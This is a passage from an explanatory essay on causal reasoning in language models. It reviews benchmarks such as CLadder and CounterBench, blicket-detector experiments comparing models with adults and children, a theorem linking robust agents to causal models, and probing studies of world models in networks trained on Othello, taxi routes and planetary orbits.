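A rule for finding common effects works whatever the variables are called, so these models can't have learned it in a general form. Their failure closely resembles that of Marcus's network, which copied only even numbers. The training questions also used the same few letters every time, so they did little to teach the models that the letters are interchangeable.

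### Reasoning models and the PC algorithm

Reasoning models did much better without any training on the test. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, had them follow the PC algorithm, a standard method for finding causal graphs, which they divided into four stages:

1. Link every pair of variables, then remove the link between any two that are independent, whether on their own or given other variables.
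2. Look for trios X–Z–Y in which X and Y have no link. If Z is not among the variables that make X and Y independent, point both arrows at Z.
3. Add any further arrows that must follow, for instance because the opposite direction would create a loop.
4. Check whether the claim is true in every graph that remains.

When a single prompt outlined all four stages, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.66 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.65. With a separate, more detailed prompt for each stage, they scored 0.84 and 0.80. o3-mini made almost no mistakes in the first two stages and made most of its errors when checking the claim against the remaining graphs.

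This is good evidence that the models can carry out a general method, but weaker evidence that they would choose it themselves, because the prompts supplied it. Sun, Nogueira and Silva (2025), in *Structured Thinking Matters*, gave Qwen3-32B less help. It scored only 0.33 when asked for a plain yes or no, and 0.48 when it first wrote out a graph of the correlations. All these scores are for the original wording and letters, and the questions had been public since 2023.

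### Adjusting for a common cause

Later in 2023, Zhijing Jin and another group of colleagues released CLadder, which supplies the causal graph as well as some probabilities. Its 10,112 yes-or-no questions cover association, intervention and counterfactuals. An invented example shows how the three can differ.

Half of a hospital's patients are severely ill and half are mildly ill. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Severity affects both who gets treated and who recovers.

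| Patients | Recover without treatment | Recover with treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 30% | 50% |
| Mildly ill | 80% | 90% |

**Association.** Treated patients are less likely to recover than untreated patients. Four-fifths of treated patients are severely ill, so their recovery rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58. The rate for untreated patients is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.70.

**Intervention.** Would treating everyone lead to more recoveries than treating nobody? Yes, it would raise the recovery rate by 0.15. As with children's height and vocabulary, the correction is to weight each group by its share of the whole population, which statisticians call the adjustment formula. Treatment raises the recovery rate by 0.2 among the severely ill and 0.1 among the mildly ill, and each group is half the population, so the overall effect is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15.

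The **counterfactual** question is whether the patients who received the treatment would have been less likely to recover without it. The differences are the same, but they are now weighted by the shares among treated patients. This gives 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the answer is again yes.

*CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2025) compared two reasoning models with GPT-4's published scores. The prescribed steps in the table are to write down the causal graph, identify the type of question and then work through the calculation.

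| Model | Overall | Association | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 62% | 63% | 63% | 61% |
| GPT-4 with prescribed steps | 70% | 83% | 67% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a 32-billion-weight version) with prescribed steps | 78% | 91% | 77% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B with prescribed steps | 84% | 94% | 90% | 72% |

The steps raised GPT-4's score by 20 points on association, which is ordinary statistics, but by less than 5 on intervention and less than 2 on counterfactuals. Three trained graduate students scored 94.8% on a sample of 100 questions, well above any of these models.

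Some CLadder questions replace the variables with invented words, so that a model might read that "zory" affects "gwet". Qwen3 scored 83% on these and 85% on questions with ordinary variables, so it wasn't relying on familiar facts about the things in the question.

### Shortcuts in CLadder

By 2026 the best models matched the graduate students. Clarke, Karn and colleagues used CLadder's program to generate 9,866 questions for *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026). With reasoning, GPT-5.2 scored 92%, GPT-5.6 Sol 93.5% and GPT-5.5 95%.

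Clarke and colleagues doubt that this shows causal reasoning. They trained a random forest, a simple type of classifier, on features such as the question's length, certain words and the first two probabilities. It scored 87% without representing causes. In the hospital example, a question might first list the recovery rates of mildly ill patients, 80% and 90%. The second is higher, so "yes" is right, and the classifier never has to weight the groups. A question would need the adjustment formula only if the treatment helped one group and harmed the other.

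Their scores for separate types of question make the picture more complicated.

| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of an intervention | 96.8% | 96.2% | 99.6% |
| Effect on those who received the treatment | 99.0% | 81.6% | 88.6% |
| Choosing which variables to adjust for | 62.2% | 82.4% | 92.4% |
| Counterfactuals without chance | 48.6% | 70.1% | 94.0% |
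| All ten types | 86.8% | 81.4% | 94.7% |

The random forest did no better than guessing on counterfactual questions where each event fixes the next, while GPT-5.5 with reasoning got 94% of them right. The surface features the random forest used can't explain GPT-5.5's score, though subtler ones might. The random forest also learned from thousands of CLadder questions with their answers. The language models may have seen such questions in training, because the test had been public for almost three years, but nobody outside the companies can check.

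Clarke and colleagues also removed the causal graph and background conditions from the questions. The accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Such a small drop is a serious problem for a test of causal reasoning, but it doesn't show that the models can't use a graph. Association questions often need only the probabilities, and in other questions the choice of probabilities may reveal which calculation to do. Removing the probabilities gave stronger evidence of a problem, because the models no longer had enough information to work out the answers but still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. They must have got some answers from the wording or from what they already knew about the subject.

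In one question, removing "hard" from "hard-working" changed GPT-5.2's answers from always right to almost always wrong. The model seems to have been answering without reasoning. On questions of that type, it scored 75% without reasoning and 99% with it, so such failures must be much rarer when it reasons.

The official answers are not entirely reliable either. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, checked 50 CLadder questions and found that eight were faulty: five were ambiguous, two lacked necessary information and one had the wrong answer. In the question with the wrong answer, the probability of "uvzi" is 0.52 × 0.58 + 0.48 × 0.23 = 0.41, but CLadder's answer is that uvzi is more likely than not. A perfect reasoner who had to guess on the seven unclear questions would score about 91% on this sample. The highest scores could therefore partly reflect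 familiarity with CLadder's conventions, though 50 questions are too few to be confident.

### A second test with a puzzling result

Clarke and colleagues tested whether success on CLadder carries over to CounterBench, a similar set of 1,200 counterfactual questions that use invented words. Every OpenAI model they tried scored between 48% and 53%, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52% even with reasoning.

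Dai and colleagues got very different results on a test of the same name and size. OLMo 3.1 32B scored 50% in Clarke's test and 68% in Dai's, where the much smaller Qwen3-4B also scored 68%. It is hard to believe that GPT-5.6 Sol is worse at counterfactuals than Qwen3-4B. Clarke's team asked for one-word answers, which probably explains some of the gap, although models should still have been able to reason before answering.

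CounterBench's wording may also have contributed to the near-chance scores. One question includes the statement that Blaf causes Ziklo, and its expected answer depends on assuming that Ziklo always follows Blaf. A model that reads "causes" as "makes more likely" could reason well and still get the wrong answer. The scores are a reason to be cautious about the CLadder results, but they aren't proof that the models lack the ability.

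### A procedure, a textbook or a program

Zečević and colleagues argued that language models "cannot be causal" because they answer correctly only when the relevant fact was in their training text. Their argument would still hold if high scores on CLadder came only from recognising its sentence patterns, and such recognition probably does explain some of the scores.

There is also evidence of a more general procedure. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, trained models on new graphs with ten variables and all the probabilities needed to answer. An answer counted only if it was within 0.01 of the correct probability. Models with at least 7 billion weights did better on levels missing from their training after reinforcement learning than after practice at giving the answer directly. In a sample of their solutions, they also made fewer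 mistakes such as treating an intervention as an observation. The 3-billion-weight model didn't benefit in this way and stopped showing its working.

Dai and colleagues found that training on one causal task improved results on another. They trained small models on 66,603 questions of 18 types, most of which gave the causal graph and asked for a probability. Qwen3-4B's score on Corr2Cause, where the model has to find the graph, rose from 0.32 to 0.48. The score is still low, but wording patterns learned from the training questions are unlikely to explain the improvement on a different task. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned about common effects in nearly the same way under eight combinations of content and prompt. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was less consistent unless it reasoned step by step.

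The models almost certainly learned the procedure from textbooks and similar writing, and some seem to depend on the textbook form. Before its extra training, Qwen3-8B got 35% of Dai's questions right in symbols, 20% as stories and 16% as computer code, although all three forms came from the same kinds of causal structure. But a model that applies a textbook formula to new numbers, as GPT-4 did with its chains of invented words, is doing more than reciting facts, which counts against Zečević and colleagues' conjecture. A learned procedure seems to best explain much of the success of the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, though shortcuts also seem to have helped on CLadder.

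Code execution can't explain most of these results. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar used programs only to pass each stage's output to the next, and Lu's models wrote out their calculations as text. In practice, however, models that analyse data usually write programs and run them. *CausalDS* (2026) tested models as data-science agents on causal questions, and GPT-6 came first with a pass rate of 96%, compared with 79% for Gemini. When a model uses code, the program does the arithmetic. The claim that the neural network "cannot be causal" might still hold for the network alone, but not for the network and program together. That combination is close to the one Marcus recommends.

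The model still has to write a program that runs and does the right calculation. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) tried to separate these two requirements by giving models one chance to repair code that failed to run. Code that runs can still lead to the wrong conclusion about causes. If the model leaves out severity in the hospital example, the program will correctly calculate that treated patients recover less often, and the model may conclude that the treatment does harm.

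## Finding causes by experiment

Corr2Cause and CLadder supply the evidence a model needs to answer their questions. Scientists usually have to collect their own evidence, and often they can get it only by running an experiment.

### What watching can't settle

Suppose a box has a light and a buzzer. Each is on half the time, and 90% of the time they are both on or both off. In one design, the light comes on at random and usually triggers the buzzer. In the other, the buzzer comes on at random and usually triggers the light. If the trigger is too fast to see, someone who only watches can't tell the designs apart, because P(buzzer | light) = 0.9 in both.

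Switching the light on by hand tells the two boxes apart. In the first box, P(buzzer | do(light)) = 0.9. In the second, the light doesn't affect the buzzer, so P(buzzer | do(light)) = 0.5.

In 2022 Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem. As *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises it, observations leave the effects of interventions undetermined for almost all structural causal models. "Almost all" means that if we picked a model's numbers at random, the chance of getting an exception would be zero. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) proves a related result with no exceptions, that observations never determine the effects of every possible intervention. Extra assumptions can help, as they did with altitude and temperature, but then the missing information comes from the assumptions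 rather than the data.

*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) gives this as one reason why training a system to predict observations need not teach it about interventions, at least in the worst case. But the theorem covers only observational data, and Pearl has accepted that text can also report what happened when people intervened. Anyone who reads "I switched the light on by hand, and half the time the buzzer stayed silent" can tell which box it was. Models that can run programs or operate equipment can also intervene themselves.

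If nobody has written about a box, a model can't learn how it works from reports. It has to know how to experiment, and it is less obvious that it could learn this by reading.

### Learning from records of other people's experiments

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a small network and five variables, A to E. Each round had a new causal graph. An expert program first set each variable in turn and observed the others. It was then told which variable to maximise, worked out the graph from its results, and made the best intervention. The network learned only by copying the expert's recorded actions and never acted during training.

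In the training graphs, D never affected E, even indirectly, though the two could correlate through a common cause. In the hardest test, changing D was the best way to raise E. The network earned close to the maximum reward, which it could not have done if it had learned that D never affects E. Its choices were closer to the best ones than those made by simple rules, such as following correlations or repeating whichever action had raised the target most.

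A second experiment used ten variables, and a cue marked the five that mattered. The network learned to test each marked variable once and ignore the rest, even for sets of five that had not appeared in training.

This doesn't contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, because the records contained interventions and the network could make its own when tested. Follow-up experiments confirmed that observation alone was not enough during testing. The network had learned a method from the records, and it used its own tests to find the facts about each new graph.

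Lampinen and colleagues then tried Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights that had been trained only to predict text. It played a game with objects of various colours, shapes and textures. Picking up an object that was unique in one of these features earned a reward, but the model was not told which feature mattered. It could change an object to make it unique in some way, then pick it up to see whether that earned the reward. The prompt contained four worked examples in which the hidden feature was always one of the same two, such as colour or shape. Chinchilla could still discover when the third feature was the one that mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

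The model had a good deal of help, since the researchers chose the examples that worked best on the two familiar features and the model picked its actions from a list. The graphs in the earlier experiments were also small and had no loops. Even so, Lampinen and colleagues have a good answer to Pearl's 2018 argument that a system trained on data stays at the level of association. They point out that the experimental results in a scientific paper don't become mere observations when someone reads the paper instead of writing it.

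### The blicket detector

The blicket detector, which Gopnik and Sobel introduced in 2000, is a standard way for psychologists to study how people find causes by experiment. It is a box that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. Blickets look no different from the other objects, so people can find them only by seeing what the box does. Some boxes light up when any one blicket is on them, and others only when all the blickets are on them at once.

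Suppose there are four objects, and A and B are the blickets.

| On the box | Any one blicket works | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | Lights | Dark |
| B alone | Lights | Dark |
| C alone, or D alone | Dark | Dark |
| All except A | Lights | Dark |
| All except B | Lights | Dark |
| All except C, or all except D | Lights | Lights |

Testing the objects one at a time fully identifies the first kind of box. With the second kind, the box stays dark in all four tests, so the blickets could be any of 11 groups of two or more objects, or there could be none. Leaving out one object at a time fully identifies the second kind of box but not the first. Neither rule is inherently harder to discover, but someone who expects single causes will tend to choose tests that suit the first.

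Adults tend to expect single causes. When the evidence suggests that a box needs two blickets together, four-year-olds usually apply that rule to new objects, while adults often go back to assuming that one blicket is enough. Children also seem to explore both kinds of box about equally. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), 85 children experimented freely, performing an average of 12.45 actions when both blickets were needed and 12.39 when either was enough.

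Early language models had mixed results. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022), GPT-3 gave the right answers when one of two objects had turned the machine on and the other hadn't. Google's LaMDA did very badly on harder versions, and *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) suggested that this kind of learning might need exploration as well as language.

*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) let models explore a text-game version of the detector with four or eight objects, two of them blickets. A model could put objects on the detector or take them off, up to 32 times, and then had to say which were blickets. Models did worse when both blickets were needed to activate the detector, and worse again with eight objects. A program that always chose the most informative test solved every version. Some leading models sometimes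 explored less efficiently than a program that moved objects at random.

Poor exploration was only part of the problem. When the researchers gave the models that program's results, which contained everything needed to identify the blickets, all of them improved on the "both needed" boxes, but only DeepSeek's reasoning model came close to a perfect score. When the evidence was ambiguous, most models also preferred "any one works", as adults do but four-year-olds don't. GX-Chen and colleagues suspect that the models learned this preference from text written by adults. The researchers reduced the preference considerably by making a model list many possible rules and then choose tests to eliminate them.

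However, the models have not inherited all of adults' habits of thinking about causes. If the grass is wet and you learn that the sprinkler was on, rain becomes a less likely explanation, but people usually lower their estimate of rain too little. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, most models lowered it more than people did.

### GPT-5 against 306 adults

*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) compared six models directly with people. There were four objects, two of which worked the machine. A third of the 306 adults chose their own tests. To succeed, a person or model had to identify both the right objects and the right rule.

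| | Both needed | Any one works |
|---|---|---|
| Adults choosing their own tests | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

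Every model found "both needed" harder, though GPT-5 found it only slightly harder and beat the average adult on both rules. When GPT-5 succeeded on the harder rule, it used 10.4 tests on average, compared with 11.2 for successful adults. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that models still lag behind the best human explorers, but they defined those explorers as people with perfect scores, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy. Those people did need fewer tests, about 8.5. The 24 trials were six arrangements repeated four times each, so they are less informative than 24 separate problems.

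### Experiments with more variables

A puzzle with four objects and two rules is very small. Two studies from late 2026 used larger systems, and both were designed so that remembered facts would not help.

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gave variables meaningless names and asked models to find the direct causes of an outcome on a limited budget. Finding direct causes requires controlled experiments. For example, if raising A by 1 raises B by 2, and raising B by 1 raises the outcome by 3, then raising A by 1 raises the outcome by 6. A looks like a direct cause, but it has no effect if the experimenter holds B fixed.

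Claude Sonnet 4.6 found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 systems when it was given the results of controlled experiments, but in only 9 when the experiments had left the other variables free to vary. It almost never ran controlled experiments on its own, and ran none in 15 trials where the researchers showed it the whole graph and asked only for the sizes of the effects. Liu and colleagues studied 13 models in 3,802 runs with linear effects. Of the errors they could explain, they traced 94% to the choice of experiments rather than the reasoning afterwards.

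A written five-step procedure got three models to run controlled experiments, and they then solved 87%, 73% and 40% of the systems. GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without being told to and solved all of the systems. Two other models also ran them unprompted but solved only 60% and 53%, so running controlled experiments isn't enough to ensure success. The models could observe every variable, which is an important simplification because real systems often have hidden causes.

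*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) includes hidden causes. In its main task, the output of a system such as a greenhouse or a data centre has dropped, and the model has 15 experiments to find a fix. The system has about 25 controls with realistic names but randomly assigned effects, so ordinary knowledge about greenhouses can mislead the model. A model passes if it explains the cause correctly and its fix recovers at least 90% of the possible improvement.

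GPT-6 Astra passed 43% of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 17%. In its first run, Astra tested a control that mattered in 94% of cases, but tried a working combination in only half. When there were two independent causes, no model fixed the system more than 6% of the time. A simple program that ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them found a working fix 51% of the time, compared with 53% for Astra, though the program couldn't explain the causes well. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026) also found that a standard statistical method did better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but they describe their results as a check on a test that still needs adjusting.

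The ACED results are harsh partly by design, since an engineer who knew greenhouses would normally be right to use that knowledge. The main results also include no human scores for comparison. They still show that the best models of autumn 2026 can carry out an investigation but often stop before they have found the right dose or the second cause.

### Gopnik's case

Gopnik has long argued that babies and young children learn as scientists do, by experimenting and revising their beliefs. In a 2026 talk reported by the John Templeton Foundation, she again contrasted passing on existing knowledge with discovering something new. She said four-year-olds were "incredibly good" at thinking of something new, then added, "Grownups, not so good. Large models, terrible." Asked what would change her mind, she described a system that explored the real world by itself and changed its views as a result.

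There is good evidence that acting helps people find causes. In the study by Samiei and colleagues, which Gopnik co-authored, some participants chose their tests freely, while others watched those tests and saw the same results. When both objects were needed, 69% of those who chose identified the right ones, compared with only 45% of those who watched. A third group proposed their own tests but saw the results of someone else's, and only 12% succeeded. Their low score may partly reflect confusion, since the results didn't match the tests they had proposed.

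However, "terrible" is hard to defend as a description of the best models. GPT-5 solved 46 of its 48 trials in the same study. On the tool task, Gopnik and her colleagues had found that children did better than models, but later models caught up with adults. Models still mostly haven't met Gopnik's stricter standard, exploring the real world, because blicket games and the ARC-AGI-3 games that GPT-6 Astra explores are software. Language models have also planned and carried out laboratory experiments, but people set up the equipment and choose the subject.

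It is harder to judge whether models meet the other half of her standard, changing their views. A two-year-old keeps what she learns, but using a model doesn't normally change its weights, so what it discovers lasts only as long as its notes or the record of the conversation. In ACED, models normally saw only their latest result and their own notes. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra see the whole history, its pass rate rose from 41% to 56%.

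### What an adaptable agent must have learned

Marcus argues that a system without a model of the world will be unreliable when circumstances change. Richens and Everitt proved a version of this claim in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). They showed that an agent that makes good decisions after a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it, whatever the agent's design or training.

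The box with the light and buzzer shows how the proof works. An agent bets on whether the buzzer will sound, and wins 1 if it is right. In a fraction p of the rounds, someone switches the light on by hand. In the rest, someone disconnects the buzzer. The agent knows p, but not which kind of round it is in.

1. If the light triggers the buzzer, the buzzer sounds in 0.9 × p of the rounds. A good agent therefore bets on silence until 0.9 × p reaches 0.5, at p = 0.56, and on the buzzer after that.
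2. If the buzzer triggers the light, the buzzer sounds in only 0.5 × p of the rounds. Betting on it is never better than betting on silence.
3. Someone who sees only the bets can therefore work out which box it is. Dividing 0.5 by the value of p at which the agent switches gives P(buzzer | do(light)) = 0.9.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. If it switched at p = 0.6, it would lose at most 0.08 per round compared with the best bet, and the calculation would give 0.83 instead of 0.9. Richens and Everitt call this loss regret. They prove that the recovered model is exact when regret is zero, and that its error grows in proportion to regret when regret is small. With more variables, the same method recovers the causal graph of everything that affects the payoff, including variables the agent can't see.

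The theorem has several conditions, and language models clearly fail to meet one of them.

| Condition | Do language models meet it? |
|---|---|
| The agent's decision doesn't affect the things it is betting on | Yes when they answer questions, no when they act as agents |
| The best decision depends on how the environment behaves | Usually |
| The environment isn't one of the rare, finely balanced exceptions | Almost always |
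| The agent decides well after every change to any relevant variable, and after any mixture of such changes | Not as far as anyone has shown |

The last condition is very demanding. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. If she is told what the treatment does, she should be able to judge who is at risk without first experimenting on them. The theorem requires this for every possible treatment, side effect and disease. Models that change their answer when someone rewords a sentence or moves a car wash question into computer code are far from that standard, even within narrow subjects.

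The theorem therefore doesn't prove that language models have causal models. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer changes has learned part of the causal model, but they didn't prove this. They also point out that rewarding an agent for adapting won't teach it a causal model if its training data don't contain the necessary information. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a similar result for agents whose actions do change their environment, but agents that look only one step ahead needn't have learned what their actions lead to.

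The result supports Marcus's claim that a system without an adequate causal model of its surroundings will decide badly after at least one possible change to them. The result doesn't support his view that the model has to be explicit or that engineers have to build it in. The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's decisions alone, so the network could store that information in any form.

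## World models inside networks: Othello, Manhattan and planetary orbits

Richens and Everitt's theorem shows how to infer an agent's causal model from its decisions. Anyone who has a network's weights can also look for a world model directly in its activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token. If the network tracks some part of the world, such as the pieces on a board, that information should be somewhere in those numbers.

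To look for a representation of the board inside the network, researchers train a probe, a small separate classifier that tries to identify the state of the board from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds on new games, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, the researchers edit the activations until the probe gives a different board, then check whether the network's moves change to match.

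### Learning Othello from lists of moves

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used both methods on a network that had learned the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. To know who owns a square, one has to follow every change since the start of the game.

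The researchers trained a small transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. It received only lists of squares, without the rules, a board or any indication that C4 is next to C5. Training reduced the share of its preferred next moves that were illegal from 93% to 0.01%. Memorised games can't explain this, because a network trained without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

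The probes classified each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe can only compute weighted sums of the activations, whereas a nonlinear one has a hidden layer of its own. The table gives the lowest error rate across the network's layers.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

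The untrained network matters as a comparison because even random weights pass on some information about the moves, and a powerful probe might work out part of the board by itself. The drop from 25.4% to 1.7% must come from what the network learned.

Li and colleagues then edited the network's internal activations to change the state of a square. Suppose it is black's turn, C3 is empty, C4 is white and C5 is black. Black can play C3, because that traps the disc on C4. If an edit turns C4 black, C3 should no longer be legal, unless it traps a disc in another direction. Li and colleagues made 1,000 edits and compared the network's top choices with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each legal move it missed and each illegal move it included as an error. The average fell from 2.68 errors without the edit to 0.12 with it. On another 1,000 boards that could never arise in a legal game,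 it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have learned those positions from its training games, so this is strong evidence that it was using a representation of the board.

### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes did badly because they were trained to identify the wrong feature. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to identify whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%.

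Suppose one number in the activations is +1 when a square is "mine" and −1 when it is "yours". On black's turns +1 means black, but on white's turns it means white. A linear probe for colour uses the same weights on every turn, so it can do no better than chance on occupied squares. On average, about 53% of squares are empty. A probe that classified all of those correctly and half of the rest would be right 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.5 = 77% of the time, close to the colour probe's 75%.

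This also made editing much simpler. If x is the list of activations and v is the probe's direction for "mine" on a particular square, the edit is

x′ = x + α × v

where α sets the size of the change. Adding the vector at each layer reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they removed a disc.

A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a world model, because the researchers may have looked for the wrong concept. In a related point about tacit knowledge, Budding argues that whether anyone can describe a structure inside a network depends partly on the concepts they bring to it.

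### A list of local rules

Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the network often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where they could read the whole board, so it may not always work out the board first. As the board fills up, a larger share of the empty squares are legal moves, so simpler methods may be enough. But editing the network's representation of the board still changed its moves late in the game, which suggests that it uses several methods at once.

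In 2024 the pseudonymous researcher jylin04 and colleagues examined such a network's computations and concluded that it had learned a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules, rather than one coherent model. One such rule might make the network more likely to predict C3 when C3 is empty, C4 is "yours" and C5 is "mine".

Such rules can still be completely accurate. A move is legal if a straight line from an empty square passes through one or more of the opponent's discs and ends at one of the player's own. A standard board has only 960 such patterns for its 60 playable squares. A network with a separate detector for each pattern would never make an illegal move as long as it tracked the board correctly, yet it would have no general concept of a line. A person who knows the rule can also play on a 10-by-10 board, but those detectors wouldn't cover the extra squares. Marcus's copying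 network had a similar limitation, because it had to learn each digit separately.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, found further signs that such networks learn what they need to predict moves and not much more. They took networks already trained to predict moves and trained them further to output the whole board. The boards often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. What the networks had learned still helped with other tasks. A transformer first trained to predict moves could tell which colour had more discs 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one trained on this task from scratch.

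### Two routes to the same corner

A high rate of legal moves can also overstate how well a network models the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Connect 4 with 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until every column is full. A program that chooses columns at random will nearly always make a legal move, without using any information about the board.

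They looked for something more demanding, using the streets of Manhattan, where mistakes are easy to see. They generated routes from the start and end points of real taxi rides, on a map with 4,580 intersections, and trained transformers to predict the next direction, such as north or east. One network learned from shortest routes, a second from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, to imitate traffic, and a third from random wandering.

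Their main test uses the fact that where you can go next depends on where you are, not on how you got there. Suppose two drivers with the same destination reach the same corner, one by going north and then east, the other by going east and then north. Any directions that work for one must work for the other. The researchers had the network produce 30 continuations after one route, then checked whether it gave every turn in them a probability of at least 1% after the other route.

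They also forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's choice at a given step with a random legal turn. The network then had to find a route from there.

| | Shortest routes | Routes with traffic | Random wandering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal (rounded) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Linear probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Accepts the same continuations after both routes | 10% | 5% | 50% |
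| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes with 1% detours | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes with 10% detours | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes with 50% detours | 0% | 0% | 97% |

The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time, but about a third of its trips failed when each step had a 1% chance of a detour. Its training routes averaged about 40 tokens, and at that length about a third of trips would include a detour. This suggests that a single detour usually made a trip fail. Shortest routes never include a recovery from a wrong turn, so the network had no examples of recovery to learn from.

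Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the map that the third network's directions implied. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route made no sense without it. The resulting map had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. Occasional mistakes don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers added random mistakes to correct routes as often as the network made them, the map came out much closer to the real one.

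However, this same network still gave valid directions 97% of the time when half of its turns were open to replacement. The drawing program, rather than the network, produced the false streets, and the network evidently didn't need a perfect map to recover from detours. Its 50% score on the two-route test is also less bad than it looks, because a pair fails if even one of 30 continuations is rejected. If each continuation had an independent 2.3% chance of rejection, half of the pairs would fail.

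The researchers also ran the two-route test on Li's Othello networks, using different sequences of moves that led to the same board. The network trained on random games passed 98% of the time, and the one trained on championship games 0%. When 10% of moves were forced, the first network completed legal games 97% of the time and the second 5%. The two networks had the same design, so the difference must come from the training games. Championship games are fewer and contain only the kinds of positions that good players reach. Variety in training also mattered in Lake and Baroni's experiment with invented languages.

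Communications of the ACM's *Despite its Impressive Output, Generative AI Doesn’t Have a Coherent Understanding* overstated the study's main finding by presenting it as a result about the best large language models. The taxi networks in the study had at most 1.5 billion weights and were not trained on natural language.

The study also included a smaller test of real language models, on puzzles about three people in three seats. Once A is in seat 1, learning that B is in seat 2 tells you the same as learning that C is in seat 3, so a model should judge any further statement the same way in both cases. GPT-4 solved every puzzle with a complete set of clues, but was consistent in only 21% of comparisons between equivalent sets of clues. Each comparison used five statements, and one disagreement was enough to fail. If its judgements were independent, they would have matched on about 73% of individual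 statements. That is still poor for such a small puzzle, but GPT-4 predates reasoning models.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also makes apples fall. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn about this force too. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation (R² above 0.9999).

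They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, which is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For our own solar system they gave it 1% of the true forces. A network that already used Newton's law should have needed little more, but its forces were badly wrong.

In a larger version, the researchers used a program to find a formula that fit the network's outputs. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. In one formula, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass. When the researchers gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program found Newton's law all five times.

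A light planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so the network may not have been able to work out the mass from the positions. To allow for this, the researchers included two true forces from each test system in the training data. Within one system only the distance changes, so a network that used Newton's law could have calculated the other forces from either of those two. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the formula was still wrong.

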